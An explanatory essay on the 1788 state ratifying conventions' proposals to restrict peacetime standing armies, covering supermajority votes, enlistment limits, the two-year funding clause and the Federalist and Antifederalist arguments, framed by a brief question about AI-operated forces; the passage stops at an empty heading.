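# The 1788 proposals to restrict peacetime standing armies, and whether they suit AI-operated forces

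## What did Americans in 1788 mean by a standing army?

In September 1787 a convention in Philadelphia finished drafting the U.S. Constitution and sent it to the states for approval. Several of the state conventions that approved it in 1788 also asked for amendments, some of which would have made it harder for Congress to keep an army in peacetime. These proposals included requiring a two-thirds or three-fourths vote instead of a simple majority, limiting how long soldiers could enlist, and a few related checks. The First Congress voted down the main proposals in 1789. The Bill of Rights, the ten amendments the states ratified by December 1791, contains none of them.

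The delegates who wrote these safeguards had armies of people in mind. In an AI-operated force, AI systems do much of the work of soldiers and junior officers, including carrying out orders. Whether the safeguards would suit such a force depends a good deal on what the delegates feared.

### Soldiers by trade

A standing army was a force of paid, professional soldiers that a government kept in peacetime. People also called them regular troops, or regulars. The alternative was the militia, made up of ordinary citizens whom their state organised for part-time military service.

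The Scottish economist Adam Smith, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), distinguished regulars from militiamen by their main occupation and how they earned their living. A regular drills as his main occupation and lives on his pay, while a militiaman drills occasionally and remains mainly a labourer or shopkeeper. Smith thought they differed most in obedience, because a man who answers to an officer once a week and otherwise runs his own affairs never acquires the habits of one who gets up and goes to bed on an officer's orders. He saw this as a military advantage of regulars, since he thought ready obedience mattered more in modern war than skill with weapons. It also helps to explain why people feared regulars, since soldiers who obey at once will also obey a bad order at once.

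Smith partly shared the fear of standing armies. He thought they were dangerous wherever the generals had no personal stake in upholding the constitution. He gave the two usual examples, Caesar's army, which destroyed the Roman republic, and Oliver Cromwell's, which expelled the English Parliament.

A force of any size could count as a standing army. Alexander Hamilton, a New York lawyer and one of the Constitution's main defenders, wrote in *The Federalist 24* (1787) that permanent paid garrisons on the western frontier would amount to a standing army, "a small one indeed, but not the less real for being small." In June 1784, according to American Heritage's *1784 Two Hundred Years Ago* (2026), Congress set up one regiment of 700 men, which with another 80 men at Fort Pitt and West Point made up the entire army of the United States. Even a force this small met opposition. According to an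 editorial note in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 16*, the New England delegates opposed a standing army in one roll call after another that spring. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts moved a resolution describing peacetime standing armies as "inconsistent with the principles of republican governments."

### Why "in time of peace" mattered

Almost nobody objected to an army during a war. Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 26* (1787) that few people would seriously argue against raising forces to put down a rebellion or resist an invasion, and that the complaint was only about keeping troops when there was neither. The dispute was therefore limited to armies "in time of peace", a phrase that appears in nearly every text on the subject, including the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that governed the United States before the Constitution. Hamilton's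 *Continental Congress Report on a Military Peace Establishment* (1783) quotes the Articles' rule that in time of peace a state could keep up only the forces Congress judged necessary.

Americans debating the Constitution disagreed about whether the few troops on the frontier were a peacetime standing army. Hamilton counted the frontier garrisons as one. A pseudonymous opponent of the Constitution, A Democratic Federalist, argued in October 1787 that the few troops on the Ohio were on war service, because the settlers were never at peace with the Native peoples of the region, and that Congress would disband them once the danger had passed. Any rule about peacetime armies needs somebody to decide when the country is at peace, and on a frontier where fighting rarely stopped, that decision could determine whether the rule applied.

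### Where the fear came from

Much of the American idea of a standing army came from England. The Stuart kings quarrelled with Parliament for most of the seventeenth century, which led to a civil war. According to the introduction to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *English Bill of Rights, 1689* (2024), Cromwell, who had led Parliament's army against the king, then ruled arbitrarily himself. After the monarchy returned, Hamilton wrote, Charles II kept 5,000 regular troops in peacetime on his own authority, and his brother James II raised the number to 30,000. James paid them out of his civil list, his income for running his household and government, so he did not need to ask Parliament for the money.

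Parliament drove James out and in 1689 passed a Bill of Rights. Its sixth clause made "raising or keeping a standing army within the kingdom in time of peace" illegal without Parliament's consent. This moved the decision from the king to Parliament but did not limit what Parliament could decide. Parliament went on consenting to an army, usually a year at a time, by voting money for it and passing the mutiny acts that kept soldiers under military discipline.

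The colonists' own experience was more recent. Britain kept troops in America after the Seven Years' War ended in 1763, and in 1768 it sent regiments to Boston. The stated purpose, according to *The Occupation of 1768 and the Threat to Boston* by Hugh Evans of the National Park Service, was to enforce new taxes and protect the officials who collected them. Boston had around 15,000 people, and the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Road to Revolution* gives an estimate that one in three adult men in the town was now a British soldier. The soldiers manned checkpoints and competed with locals for part-time work. In March 1770, soldiers fired into a crowd and killed five people in the Boston Massacre.

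The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 1* (2024) notes that the Declaration of Independence of 1776 listed among its grievances that the king had kept "Standing Armies without the Consent of our legislatures." The words "our legislatures" were central to the complaint, because Parliament's consent did not reassure Bostonians, who had no seats there.

The new states repeated the warning when they wrote their own declarations of rights. Virginia's, of 1776, described a militia made up of "the body of the people" as the natural defence of a free state, and added that peacetime standing armies "should be avoided, as dangerous to liberty." The sentence is still there, almost word for word, in the *Constitution of Virginia* in 2026. Hamilton went through a printed collection of the state constitutions and sorted what he found:

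| State | Wording on peacetime armies, by Hamilton's account |
|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, North Carolina | They "ought not" to exist |
| New Hampshire, Massachusetts, Delaware, Maryland | They ought not to exist without the legislature's consent |
| New York | No bill of rights, and nothing in its constitution |

Hamilton called the Pennsylvania and North Carolina wording "rather a caution than a prohibition," and he was right. Both are declaratory clauses, which say what ought to happen but supply no rule that a vote or a court could apply, so a legislature that wants an army can still keep one. His survey was incomplete, though, because the collection he used left out Virginia's declaration. He had heard that one or two states had bills of rights missing from it, and he assured readers that those too recognised the legislature's authority over armies. Virginia's contains no such recognition,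 and its "should be avoided" is much closer to Pennsylvania's "ought not" than to the consent formula of Massachusetts.

### What the Constitution provided

The drafters in Philadelphia gave Congress the power to "raise and support Armies" and made the President commander in chief. *The Constitution of the United States* (National Archives transcription) sets no special voting rule for this power, so an army bill passes like any other, by a simple majority in each house and with the President's signature. The drafters wrote in a supermajority where they wanted one, requiring a two-thirds vote to expel a member of Congress, convict in an impeachment, approve a treaty or override a President's veto.

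The Constitution bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Congress can create a regiment with no end date, but it has to renew the funding at least every two years to keep paying for it. If Congress votes two years' money in the spring of 1790, the authority to spend it runs out in the spring of 1792. Nothing may leave the Treasury without a vote of Congress, so the soldiers' pay then stops unless Congress has voted again. The army's supporters have to win that vote in both the House and the Senate, while opponents who control either house can end the funding by doing nothing. A rule like this, under which a force or its legal authority ends on a set date unless someone acts to renew it, can be called a lapse rule.

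Hamilton expected the two-year limit on army funding to work mostly through publicity. Every two years, he argued, members of Congress would have to declare their position on the army "in the face of their constituents," and the party out of power would use the debate to its advantage. James Madison of Virginia, in *The Federalist 41* (1788), called the limit the best possible precaution against standing armies after the union of the states. The Constitution puts a time limit on no other kind of spending, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

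The two-year limit on army appropriations was a compromise. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2* (2024) reports that Charles Pinckney of South Carolina had proposed one year, following English practice, and that Gerry saw no reason for two. Roger Sherman of Connecticut answered that two years matched the timing of House elections, and that Congress might not be sitting when an annual vote fell due.

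In 1904 the Solicitor General, one of the federal government's senior lawyers, advised that the two-year limit covers only raising and supporting troops in the strict sense, not the cost of arming and equipping them. The Attorney General relied on that opinion in 1948 to approve longer funding for aircraft. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this reading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024), and Congress's own committees have taken the same view of equipment. Under this reading, the limit covers less of an army's strength as more of that strength comes from machines.

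Apart from the money clause, the Constitution set no peacetime limit on Congress's power to keep an army, though it said the states could not "keep Troops, or Ships of War in time of Peace" without Congress's consent. The delegates deliberately left Congress without such a limit. Gerry moved to cap the peacetime army at a fixed number, suggesting two or three thousand men, but the delegates defeated the motion, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the Convention's last days, George Mason of Virginia proposed adding a few words of warning about standing armies. Madison supported him because the words would discourage such armies without restraining Congress if it found one necessary, but the delegates rejected this too. Three of the delegates who stayed to the end refused to sign the Constitution, and all three mentioned the missing check on peacetime armies.

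### Ratifying and asking for changes

The Constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, each through a convention elected by its voters. Supporters took the name Federalists, and their opponents became known as Antifederalists. Nearly all the Antifederalists attacked the army clause, but for different reasons. *The Congressional Power to Raise Armies* (1971), a study of these debates, finds that some rejected a national army altogether and preferred to rely on the state militias, while others accepted that the country needed an army and wanted legal limits on it. The amendments of 1788 reflect the second view, since they called for a two-thirds vote to keep a peacetime army rather than a ban.

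The two parties also disagreed about when to amend the Constitution. As the Center for the Study of the American Constitution explains, Antifederalists wanted a second general convention to settle amendments before the new government began, while Federalists wanted to wait until they had experience with it. In the first five states to ratify, Federalists had large majorities and no convention proposed amendments. In Pennsylvania, Federalists kept the minority's amendments out of the official journal, and the minority published them in newspapers instead.

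Massachusetts broke the pattern because the Federalists there realised, after three weeks of debate, that they were about to lose. According to *John Hancock's Speech in the Massachusetts Convention* (2025), a Federalist committee went to Governor John Hancock, the convention's president, who had been at home with gout. It offered to back him for re-election and for the vice presidency if he would present as his own a list of amendments that the committee had secretly written. Hancock arrived on a litter on 30 January 1788 and proposed the amendments the next day. On 6 February the convention ratified the Constitution by 187 votes to 168.

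The conventions used recommended amendments, which were changes they asked for without making ratification depend on them. In the *Massachusetts Form of Ratification*, the delegates accepted the Constitution outright, then recommended nine changes and told the state's future members of Congress to work for them. None of the nine restricted armies, but six of the seven states still to ratify copied the method, all except Maryland. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution, in *Amendments Proposed by State Ratifying Conventions*, counts 292 requests, or 102 without the duplicates. From Virginia onward, the conventions divided their requests into two lists, one declaring rights and the other changing the powers or structure of government. People at the time called changes to the structure "alterations," though Massachusetts had used the word for its whole list.

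To become law, a request had to pass as an amendment under Article V of the Constitution. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress had to propose it, and three-fourths of the states (ten, once all thirteen had joined the Union) had to ratify it through their legislatures or special conventions. Two-thirds of the state legislatures could instead require Congress to call a new general convention, but only Virginia and New York applied for one. The requests therefore went to Congress, and anyone who wanted to limit its power over the army first had to persuade two-thirds of its members to propose the limit.

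What did the conventions ask for, and why did it fail? If Congress and the states had agreed, would requiring a larger vote or shorter enlistments have restrained an army?

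## What did each state convention ask for?

The first proposal to require a larger vote for a peacetime army came before any state convention had met. In late September 1787, Congress under the Articles of Confederation was deciding how to send the new Constitution to the states. Richard Henry Lee, a Virginia delegate who opposed it as drafted, wanted Congress to send amendments with it. According to The Amendments Project's *Restriction on standing army* (2023), he proposed that peacetime forces "ought not to be permitted" without the assent of "two thirds of the Members composing each House." Lee's rule required two thirds of all members, present or not, so an absence would have had the same effect as a vote against the army.

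Congress never sent Lee's amendments to the states. Federalists and Antifederalists reached a compromise on 28 September, according to Teaching American History's *Pennsylvania and the Federal Constitution 1787-1788*. Federalists stopped seeking Congress's endorsement of the Constitution, Antifederalists agreed to a unanimous vote to send it to the states, and Congress struck Lee's amendments from its journal.

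Pennsylvania's convention was the first to sit. On 12 December its Antifederalists asked for a long adjournment to consider amendments. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, their speaker, Robert Whitehill, quoted George Mason's complaint that the Constitution had no declaration "against the danger of standing armies in time of peace," and then read out a list of articles. The minority wrote in the seventh article that peacetime standing armies are dangerous to liberty and "ought not to be kept up," as printed in the Center's *Amendments Submitted to the Pennsylvania Convention* (2024).

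The minority's article allowed no exception for emergencies, so it was stricter than most of the declarations that followed. But it only declared a principle and set no voting rule. The minority did write a firm rule in their eleventh article, which would have barred Congress from marching a state's militia out of the state without that state's consent.

### Massachusetts, Maryland, South Carolina and New Hampshire

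Massachusetts proposed no amendment on standing armies, though at least one delegate wanted one. On 6 February 1788, the day of the final vote, Samuel Adams moved to add that the Constitution should not be read as authorising Congress "to raise standing armies, unless when necessary for the defence of the United States." The motion, in *Samuel Adams's Mass Convention Speeches*, also covered the press, conscience and the keeping of arms. It would have restrained Congress very little, since Congress would presumably have decided what was necessary. The convention's nine amendments include nothing from the motion. Their only mention of the armed forces, in the *Massachusetts Form of Ratification*, is an exception for military cases in an article on grand juries.

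Maryland's convention voted in April to ratify, by 63 to 11, and appointed a committee of thirteen to consider amendments. William Paca, a former governor, had a long list ready, which the Center publishes as *Amendments Proposed by William Paca*. It would have required the consent of "Three Fourths of the Members of each Branch of Congress" for a standing army in peacetime. The convention ultimately refused to recommend any amendments.

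South Carolina ratified on 23 May. The Center's *South Carolina Form of Ratification* (2024) shows that its delegates stated views on federal elections, the powers left to the states, direct taxes and the wording of the ban on religious tests, but asked for nothing on armies.

New Hampshire's convention was the first to adopt a limit on peacetime standing armies. On 21 June 1788 it became the ninth to ratify the Constitution, which was enough to bring the Constitution into effect. The delegates took the nine Massachusetts amendments, with some changes, and added three. The tenth article of the *New Hampshire Convention's Proposed Amendments* would have let Congress keep a standing army in peacetime only with the consent of three-fourths of the members of each branch. It would also have barred the quartering of soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent.

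New Hampshire's article is identical to Paca's except for capitals and punctuation. Paca's list had gone to a newspaper eight weeks earlier, so whoever drafted New Hampshire's article very probably had a copy. Nobody in any state asked for a higher share than three-fourths. The New Hampshire delegates did not write "present," so the natural reading is three-fourths of all members, but they were less explicit about this than Lee had been.

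### Virginia's warning and Virginia's rules

Virginia's Antifederalists began drafting before they knew whether they had the votes to make amendments a condition of ratifying. On 9 June Mason, in *George Mason to John Lamb*, sent their draft to the committee that was organising the opposition in New York. The two groups wrote to each other through go-betweens, in case curious people interfered with the letters. The draft contained four military limits:

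- Congress could not raise or keep regular troops in peacetime without the consent of two-thirds of the members of both houses.
- The President could not command the army or navy in person without the same consent.
- No soldier could enlist for more than four years, except in wartime, and then only until the war ended.
- No mutiny act could run for more than two years.

The convention's final list, of 27 June, kept the army vote and the enlistment limit but left out the clauses on personal command and mutiny acts. It also changed the army vote to require the consent of "two-thirds of the Members present, in both Houses," as the ninth article of the *Virginia Convention's Proposed Amendments* shows. A working draft, ConSource's *Amendments proposed to the new Constitution of Government*, already includes the word "present" and lacks the same two clauses.

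Virginia's delegates deliberately required the votes of only two-thirds of the members present for a standing army. Two articles earlier, they had required two-thirds of "the whole number" of senators for a commercial treaty. A treaty giving up American fishing rights needed three-fourths of the whole number of both houses, a stricter requirement than the one for an army.

Virginia's convention addressed standing armies in both of its lists of proposals. The first list was a bill of rights, and its seventeenth article declared that peacetime standing armies were dangerous to liberty and should be avoided "as far as the circumstances and protection of the community will ..." Virginia's own declaration of 1776 had no such exception. The second list proposed changes to the Constitution, including a ninth article on the vote required to keep an army in peacetime and a tenth on the four-year limit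 on enlistment.

Suppose that in peacetime 60 representatives are present and 35 vote for a new regiment. If the seventeenth article were the only limit, they could reply that the protection of the community required the regiment, and the bill would pass the House. Under the ninth article, the bill would need 40 votes and would fail, however good their reasons were. They would have to find five more votes or maintain that the country was not at peace. The tenth article would apply to each soldier separately. A man who enlisted in peacetime in May 1790 could not be bound beyond May 1794, and he could prove it with the date on his papers.

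### New York, North Carolina and Rhode Island

New York's Antifederalists wanted to make a limit on peacetime standing armies a condition of ratifying the Constitution. On 10 July 1788 John Lansing, one of their leaders, presented amendments in three groups: explanations of the Constitution, conditions of ratifying it, and recommendations. According to a newspaper report quoted in Concordia University Irvine's *July 13, 1788*, the first of the four conditions barred a peacetime standing army without the consent of two-thirds of Congress. The other three concerned taxes, the militia and federal control of elections. John Jay, a leading Federalist, replied the next day that Congress had no power to accept a conditional ratification.

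The Federalists got their way on the form of ratification. On 26 July the convention ratified "in full confidence" that, until a second general convention had met, Congress would not use certain powers over the militia, elections and taxes, or would use them only within limits. The army vote, the first of Lansing's conditions, was the only one of the four left out of that passage. The *New York Declaration of Rights, Form of Ratification, and Recommendatory Amendments* includes it only among the recommendations.

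The wording also became milder between the draft and the final text. Lansing's *Plan of Amendments* first required the consent of two-thirds of "the Members of each House," but the final text required two-thirds of only the senators and representatives present in each. His draft of the declaratory clause allowed standing armies in peacetime only in a case of "absolute Necessity," and the final text omits "absolute." New York asked for no limit on enlistment.

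New York's convention asked for a two-thirds vote to declare war, which Virginia's had not. Without that rule, a simple majority could end the limit on peacetime armies by declaring war. The convention also told New York's members of Congress to follow the spirit of the proposed amendments in the meantime, as far as the Constitution allowed.

North Carolina's first convention went further than any other in holding out for amendments. On 2 August 1788 it voted 184 to 83 "neither to ratify nor reject" the Constitution, according to Concordia University Irvine's *August 11, 1788*. The delegates resolved that Congress and a convention of the states should consider amendments before North Carolina ratified, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution. They adopted all twenty of Virginia's proposed amendments, including the two-thirds vote for a peacetime army and the four-year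 limit on enlistments, and added six more.

A second North Carolina convention ratified the Constitution in November 1789, after Congress had voted the army rule down. It adopted a much shorter list of eight amendments, which included the four-year limit on enlistment but left out the army rule. The delegates still wanted a two-thirds vote of the members present for any law regulating navigation, so they had not turned against supermajorities in general. Both lists are in the Center's *North Carolina Declaration of Rights and Amendments* (2024).

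Rhode Island ratified last, in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32. Its convention had drafted amendments in March and sent printed copies around the state, according to the Rhode Island State Archives' *Bill of Rights and Amendments*. The twelfth proposed amendment, in the Center's *Rhode Island Form of Ratification and Amendments* (2024), is the only outright ban that any convention adopted. It opens with a declaration that standing armies in peacetime "ought not to be kept up, except in cases of necessity," and therefore bars Congress from raising or keeping "regular troops" in peacetime.

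The introduction to Rhode Island's army amendment makes an exception for necessity, but the rule itself omits it, so the rule does not follow from the introduction. The state's next two amendments, on borrowing and on declaring war, repeat New York's two-thirds rules almost word for word, so the delegates apparently had New York's list in front of them. For the army amendment, they used New York's opening words but left out the two-thirds requirement. They also wrote a new introduction, which makes a copying mistake unlikely. Read strictly, the ban would have covered even the frontier garrisons, unless Congress called their duty war service.

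Pennsylvania critics of the Constitution also proposed a limit on standing armies outside any convention. In September 1788, after the state had ratified, 33 of them, including Whitehill, met at Harrisburg. They accepted that the new government would start work, and drew up a petition asking the state legislature to seek amendments. Teaching American History's *Proceedings of the Meeting at Harrisburg, in Pennsylvania* includes a request that no standing army exist in peacetime without the consent of "two thirds of both houses in Congress." The Pennsylvania minority had not asked for such a vote nine months earlier.

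| State and date | Vote needed for a peacetime army | Members counted | Enlistment limit | Declaratory clause on armies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, Sept 1787 (Lee) | Two-thirds | All | None | Yes, joined to the voting rule | One member of the Confederation Congress |
| Pennsylvania, Dec 1787 | No rule | – | None | Yes | Minority of the convention |
| Massachusetts, Feb 1788 | No rule | – | None | No | Convention's amendments omit armies |
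| Maryland, Apr 1788 (Paca) | Three-fourths | Not stated, probably all | None | No | One member of the convention |
| South Carolina, May 1788 | No rule | – | None | No | Convention's requests omit armies |
| New Hampshire, June 1788 | Three-fourths | Not stated, probably all | None | No | Adopted |
| Virginia, June 1788 | Two-thirds | Present | Four years, or the length of a war | Yes | Adopted |
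| New York, July 1788 | Two-thirds | Present | None | Yes | Adopted |
| North Carolina, Aug 1788 | Two-thirds | Present | Four years, or the length of a war | Yes | Adopted without ratifying |
| Pennsylvania, Sept 1788 (Harrisburg) | Two-thirds | Not stated | None | No | Meeting of critics |
| North Carolina, Nov 1789 | No rule | – | Four years, or the length of a war | No | Adopted |
| Rhode Island, May 1790 | Outright ban | – | None | Yes | Adopted |

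### Personal command, foreign troops and compulsory service

Three smaller proposals dealt with who could lead an army and who could serve in it. Unlike the army vote, all three would also have applied in wartime.

The first would have barred the President from leading troops in person without the consent of both houses of Congress. Mason explained why on 18 June 1788, in a debate printed in Teaching American History's *Virginia Ratifying Convention June 18, 1788*. He had no objection to a President giving orders and supervising the army from a distance, but he worried about one at the head of troops who were personally devoted to him. He asked the delegates to think what George Washington might have done with such an army if he had been ambitious, and warned that a man of Washington's character might never command again. Mason's draft nine days earlier had required the consent of two-thirds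 of both houses, but he now said a simple majority would do.

The replies were reasonable. A delegate named Lee (not Richard Henry Lee, who had no seat in the convention) said that the President would command as a civil officer, and would take the field only if he had military talent and public safety required it. George Nicholas pointed out that Congress, not the President, raised the army, and that any general might turn it against the country. A President at least had to give up his offices after four years, while no other commander had a fixed term.

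Mason answered that military commanders with no other office had destroyed liberty before, and that a President would have great civil powers as well as the command. He also thought Congress's control over raising troops gave no security in wartime, because Congress would have to raise a large army, which the President would then command "without any controul." Nicholas was right that a general could be just as dangerous, but that is only a reason to check generals too.

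Earlier that day, Mason had also warned that an impeached President on trial would keep command of the army and "may surround the Senate with 30,000 troops." His draft would have suspended the President from office during the trial. Virginia's convention adopted neither that proposal nor the limit on personal command.

New York's convention adopted a limit on the President's personal command of troops. Lansing's draft covered the army, the militia and the navy, and required the consent of Congress. In the final version, the President could not personally lead an army in the field without "the previous desire of the Congress." This wording left out the navy and covered the militia only if they formed part of an army in the field. It was stricter in one respect, because Congress had to want the President to take command beforehand and could not merely agree to his request. A simple majority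 would have been enough, since the text didn't specify a larger vote. In Maryland, Paca had proposed a similar limit that required the consent of Congress.

Only North Carolina's first convention addressed foreign troops. Its last proposed amendment would have barred Congress from bringing them into the country without the consent of two-thirds of the members present in both houses. Americans had reason to worry, since Britain had fought the Revolutionary War partly with hired German regiments. But the rule would also have applied to allies like the French troops who helped the Americans win at Yorktown. The state's second convention dropped the request.

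Only Rhode Island asked for a ban on compulsory military service, with an exception in its sixth proposed amendment for a "general invasion." Virginia and North Carolina had asked only that people with religious objections to bearing arms be allowed to pay for a substitute, which implies that the government could compel everyone else to serve. Rhode Island's declaration of rights included the same exemption, but hardly anyone would have needed it under the proposed amendment.

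### How many states asked for a larger vote?

The editors at the Center for the Study of the American Constitution counted three states for a limit on enlistment, five for the principle that the military should be subordinate to the civil power, and seven for a supermajority, though only four conventions asked for a two-thirds or three-fourths vote.

The editors' table covers nine states. Massachusetts and South Carolina asked for nothing on armies, so the seven with proposals on armies must be Pennsylvania, Maryland, New Hampshire, Virginia, New York, North Carolina and Rhode Island. Of these, only the New Hampshire, Virginia, New York and North Carolina conventions asked for a voting rule, and North Carolina had dropped its request by the time it ratified. Maryland's convention did not adopt the three-fourths rule that Paca proposed. The Pennsylvania minority proposed a declaratory clause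 with no voting rule, and Rhode Island's convention asked for a ban.

The editors' count of three states for limiting enlistment has the same problem. Virginia and North Carolina adopted a limit, but the third state is probably Maryland, where a committee approved one and the convention did not. The count of five for civil supremacy matches the texts of Pennsylvania, Virginia, New York, North Carolina and Rhode Island, although Pennsylvania's clause came from the losing side. The smaller counts also match, with two states on personal command (New York and Maryland, again through Paca), one on foreign troops and one on compulsory service.

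Including minority proposals is a fair way to measure how widely Americans held an opinion, but a poor guide to what the states formally requested. Augustine Davis, a Richmond printer, left Pennsylvania out when he published the states' amendments together in the autumn of 1788, because it had ratified unconditionally, "not even proposing an amendment," according to the Center's *Introduction* to the texts. By the summer of 1789, when the First Congress took up amendments, eleven states had ratified. Three of them had asked for a larger vote on peacetime armies, and one, Virginia, had asked for a limit on enlistment.

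## Why did the two sides disagree about limiting an army in peacetime?

Both sides called standing armies dangerous. In the *Debate in Virginia Ratifying Convention* of 14 June 1788, Madison described one as among "the greatest mischiefs that can possibly happen," and Governor Edmund Randolph said he believed every delegate at Philadelphia had felt indignation at the idea. The two sides disagreed about whether a constitution could safely restrict Congress's power to keep an army. The Philadelphia delegates had already argued about this the summer before, when two of them tried to set a maximum size for the army.

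### The cap that failed

On 18 August 1787 the delegates agreed to let Congress "raise and support" armies. Elbridge Gerry objected that nothing in the draft checked standing armies in peacetime. According to Madison's notes in the *Records of the Federal Convention*, he said that the existing Congress could not maintain an army by itself, that the new one could, and that the omission would turn people against the whole plan. He proposed a cap on peacetime troops and left the number blank, with two or three thousand in mind. Luther Martin of Maryland joined him in formally moving it. The army of 1784 had about 780 men, so the cap would have allowed one between two and a half and four times as large.

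General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina asked whether the country could raise no troops until it was attacked. His objection did not apply, because the motion allowed troops at all times and limited only their number. Gerry answered that without a restriction a few states might set up a military government. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina thought a time limit on funding would be a better safeguard, and John Langdon of New Hampshire saw no reason to distrust the people's representatives. Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey came closest to agreeing with Gerry. He said that nations usually prepare for war during peace and that some standing force might become unavoidable, but he would accept any restriction that allowed for this.

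Madison recorded that the delegates rejected the motion "nem. con.", meaning without a dissenting vote. Martin, in *Genuine Information VII* (1788), told the Maryland legislature that a majority had rejected it. The official journal originally said "nem. con." too, but someone crossed the words out, so the vote may not have been unanimous. Even if it was, the two movers may have supported the motion and been outvoted within their own delegations, because each state cast a single vote.

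In a popular story about the 1787 Constitutional Convention, quoted in Boston 1775's *The army shall not consist of more than — thousand men*, someone answers a motion to cap the army's size by proposing an amendment that would forbid any foreign enemy to invade with more than three thousand troops. Madison's notes for that day don't record this reply, but it would have been a fair objection to a fixed number, since nobody in 1787 could know how many soldiers the country would need in 1800. None of the state conventions of 1788 asked for a numerical cap.

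### What supporters of a limit feared

Supporters of a limit often treated several dangers as one. One was that rulers would turn an obedient army on the people. Edmund Pendleton, the president of Virginia's convention, had said that if the new government abused its powers, the people would meet in convention, take the powers back and punish the offenders. Patrick Henry asked how they would do this against a standing army: "Will you order them to be punished? Who shall obey these orders?" (*Patrick Henry Speech*, 5 June 1788). He doubted that the convention's mace-bearer would be a match for a disciplined regiment. Henry also thought that a President who had broken the law would have a strong reason to use the army, since he would otherwise face trial.

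In *Brutus 8* (1788), a pseudonymous New York Antifederalist explained why soldiers would obey orders to act against a legislature by quoting a speech that the British politician Pulteney had made in the House of Commons. Pulteney said that military punishment was so quick and severe that no officer dared question an order, and that an officer would drag his own father out of the House if his commander told him to. He also thought honest officers offered little protection, because the government could dismiss them all and appoint "proper tools of power" instead.

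George Mason worried that the militia would be too weak to resist. He told the Virginia convention on 14 June that rulers who wanted a standing army could first make militia service hateful by imposing harsh discipline and martial law in peacetime. The militiamen themselves would then cry out, "Give us a standing army!"

The army might also seize power for itself. Brutus, in *Brutus 10* (1788), considered this an "equal, and perhaps greater danger." He gave the usual examples of Caesar and Cromwell, and an American one. At the end of the Revolutionary War, an anonymous writer urged the army's officers to keep their arms until they received justice, and the appeal affected them "like an electric shock." Brutus thought that if Washington and a few other senior officers had supported it, the army would have refused to disband and would probably have imposed a constitution by force. Unlike a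 plot by rulers, such a coup requires soldiers to obey their general against the government.

These examples give little support to a peacetime limit, because all three armies had been fighting wars. A rule about raising troops in peacetime would not have prevented any of them from existing. It might have made the refusal to disband plainly illegal, but that would hardly have stopped officers prepared to overthrow a government. Hamilton had already conceded that war might require an army large enough to endanger liberty, which he called a calamity with "neither preventative nor cure."

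Henry and Brutus also feared that a government with an army would no longer need the people's consent. In the debate printed as *Monday, June 16, 1788*, Henry predicted "a government of force," in which tax collectors could call on soldiers for help. Madison replied that every government has to use force against people who resist its laws. He recalled a gang of smugglers at Alexandria who had been too strong for the civil authorities, and said the militia was the proper force for such cases. Madison was right that some force is unavoidable, but a government with enough regular soldiers can use it without depending on citizens' willingness to turn out for the militia.

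Brutus, in *Brutus 9* (1788), applied the point about consent to raising the army. Under the Articles of Confederation, nine of the thirteen states had to agree before Congress could raise troops, and the state legislatures had to find the men. He calculated that under the Constitution, an army of any size would need the approval of only the President, the senators of three and a half states, and fewer representatives than two states had. His figures are about right if only a bare quorum attends. The first House was to have 65 members, so 33 made a quorum and 17 a majority of that quorum, while Virginia and Massachusetts together had 18 seats. In the Senate, with 14 of 26 members present, seven votes would be enough if the Vice President broke the tie in favor.

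Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 24* that the Articles "had not imposed a single restraint" on Congress's power to keep a peacetime army, but the rule that nine of the thirteen states had to agree was surely a restraint. Brutus promised to drop his whole objection on standing armies if the Constitution kept the Confederation's restrictions, and he believed that others who shared it would be "satisfied with less." A two-thirds vote in Congress would have required about as much agreement as the nine-state rule, which set the threshold at 69 per cent, but without the second check of the state legislatures.

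### Hamilton and Madison's case against limits

Hamilton and Madison argued that nobody could know in advance how large an army the country would need. In *The Federalist 24*, Hamilton pointed out that Britain and Spain held territory on either side of the United States, had powerful navies and might act together. Some frontier posts controlled large districts and the trade with Native nations. He expected that as the country grew stronger, Britain and Spain would add troops nearby, and the United States would have to enlarge its own garrisons.

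Madison argued more generally that a country could not safely limit its own defence unless it could also limit the forces that might attack it. He traced Europe's peacetime armies to Charles VII of France in the fifteenth century, whose example the other nations had followed or been forced to follow. He acknowledged that a standing force was dangerous even when it was necessary, and that on a large scale "its consequences may be fatal."

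Nobody can foresee every danger, which is a good argument against banning a peacetime army or setting a fixed limit on its size. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a two-thirds vote, because Congress could still raise an army of any size if enough members recognised a new danger when it came. A two-thirds rule would do harm when a majority was right about a threat but more than a third of members disagreed. The argument doesn't count against a time limit that Congress can renew, such as the two-year limit on army funding.

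Hamilton and Madison also thought that limiting the national army could produce more armies. In *The Federalist 25* (1787), Hamilton argued that if frontier defence were left to the states, New York would have to pay to protect its neighbours as well as itself, and the other states would be alarmed by its troops and raise their own. Madison warned that if the Union broke up, America could have as many standing armies as it had states or confederacies. This again counts mainly against a ban, because a two-thirds rule would push defence onto the states only if Congress regularly failed to reach the required vote.

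#### Who decides when it is peacetime?

Hamilton complained that critics had never explained whether they wanted to stop Congress from raising armies in peacetime or only from "keeping them up." If they meant only the second, he argued, they had to say how long Congress could keep an army. He suggested a week, a month or a year, and saw no reason to prefer any of them. If the army could stay for as long as the danger did, the national government would have to decide when the danger had ended.

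Hamilton added that a government plotting against the people could always find a danger to justify an army. It could blame Spain or Britain for stirring up attacks on the frontier, or provoke a foreign power and then appease it with timely concessions. Even A Democratic Federalist, who opposed the Constitution, had counted the troops on the Ohio as on war service.

This objection also applies to the two-thirds votes the conventions later requested, because each covered only a "time of peace." A simple majority that wanted a new regiment could call a frontier raid a war. Congress could also raise an army by a simple majority during a war. It would need two-thirds to keep that army after the war, but none of the conventions said how soon it had to vote. The two-year funding limit avoids both problems because it applies in war and peace and runs from a date.

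#### Waiting for the first blow

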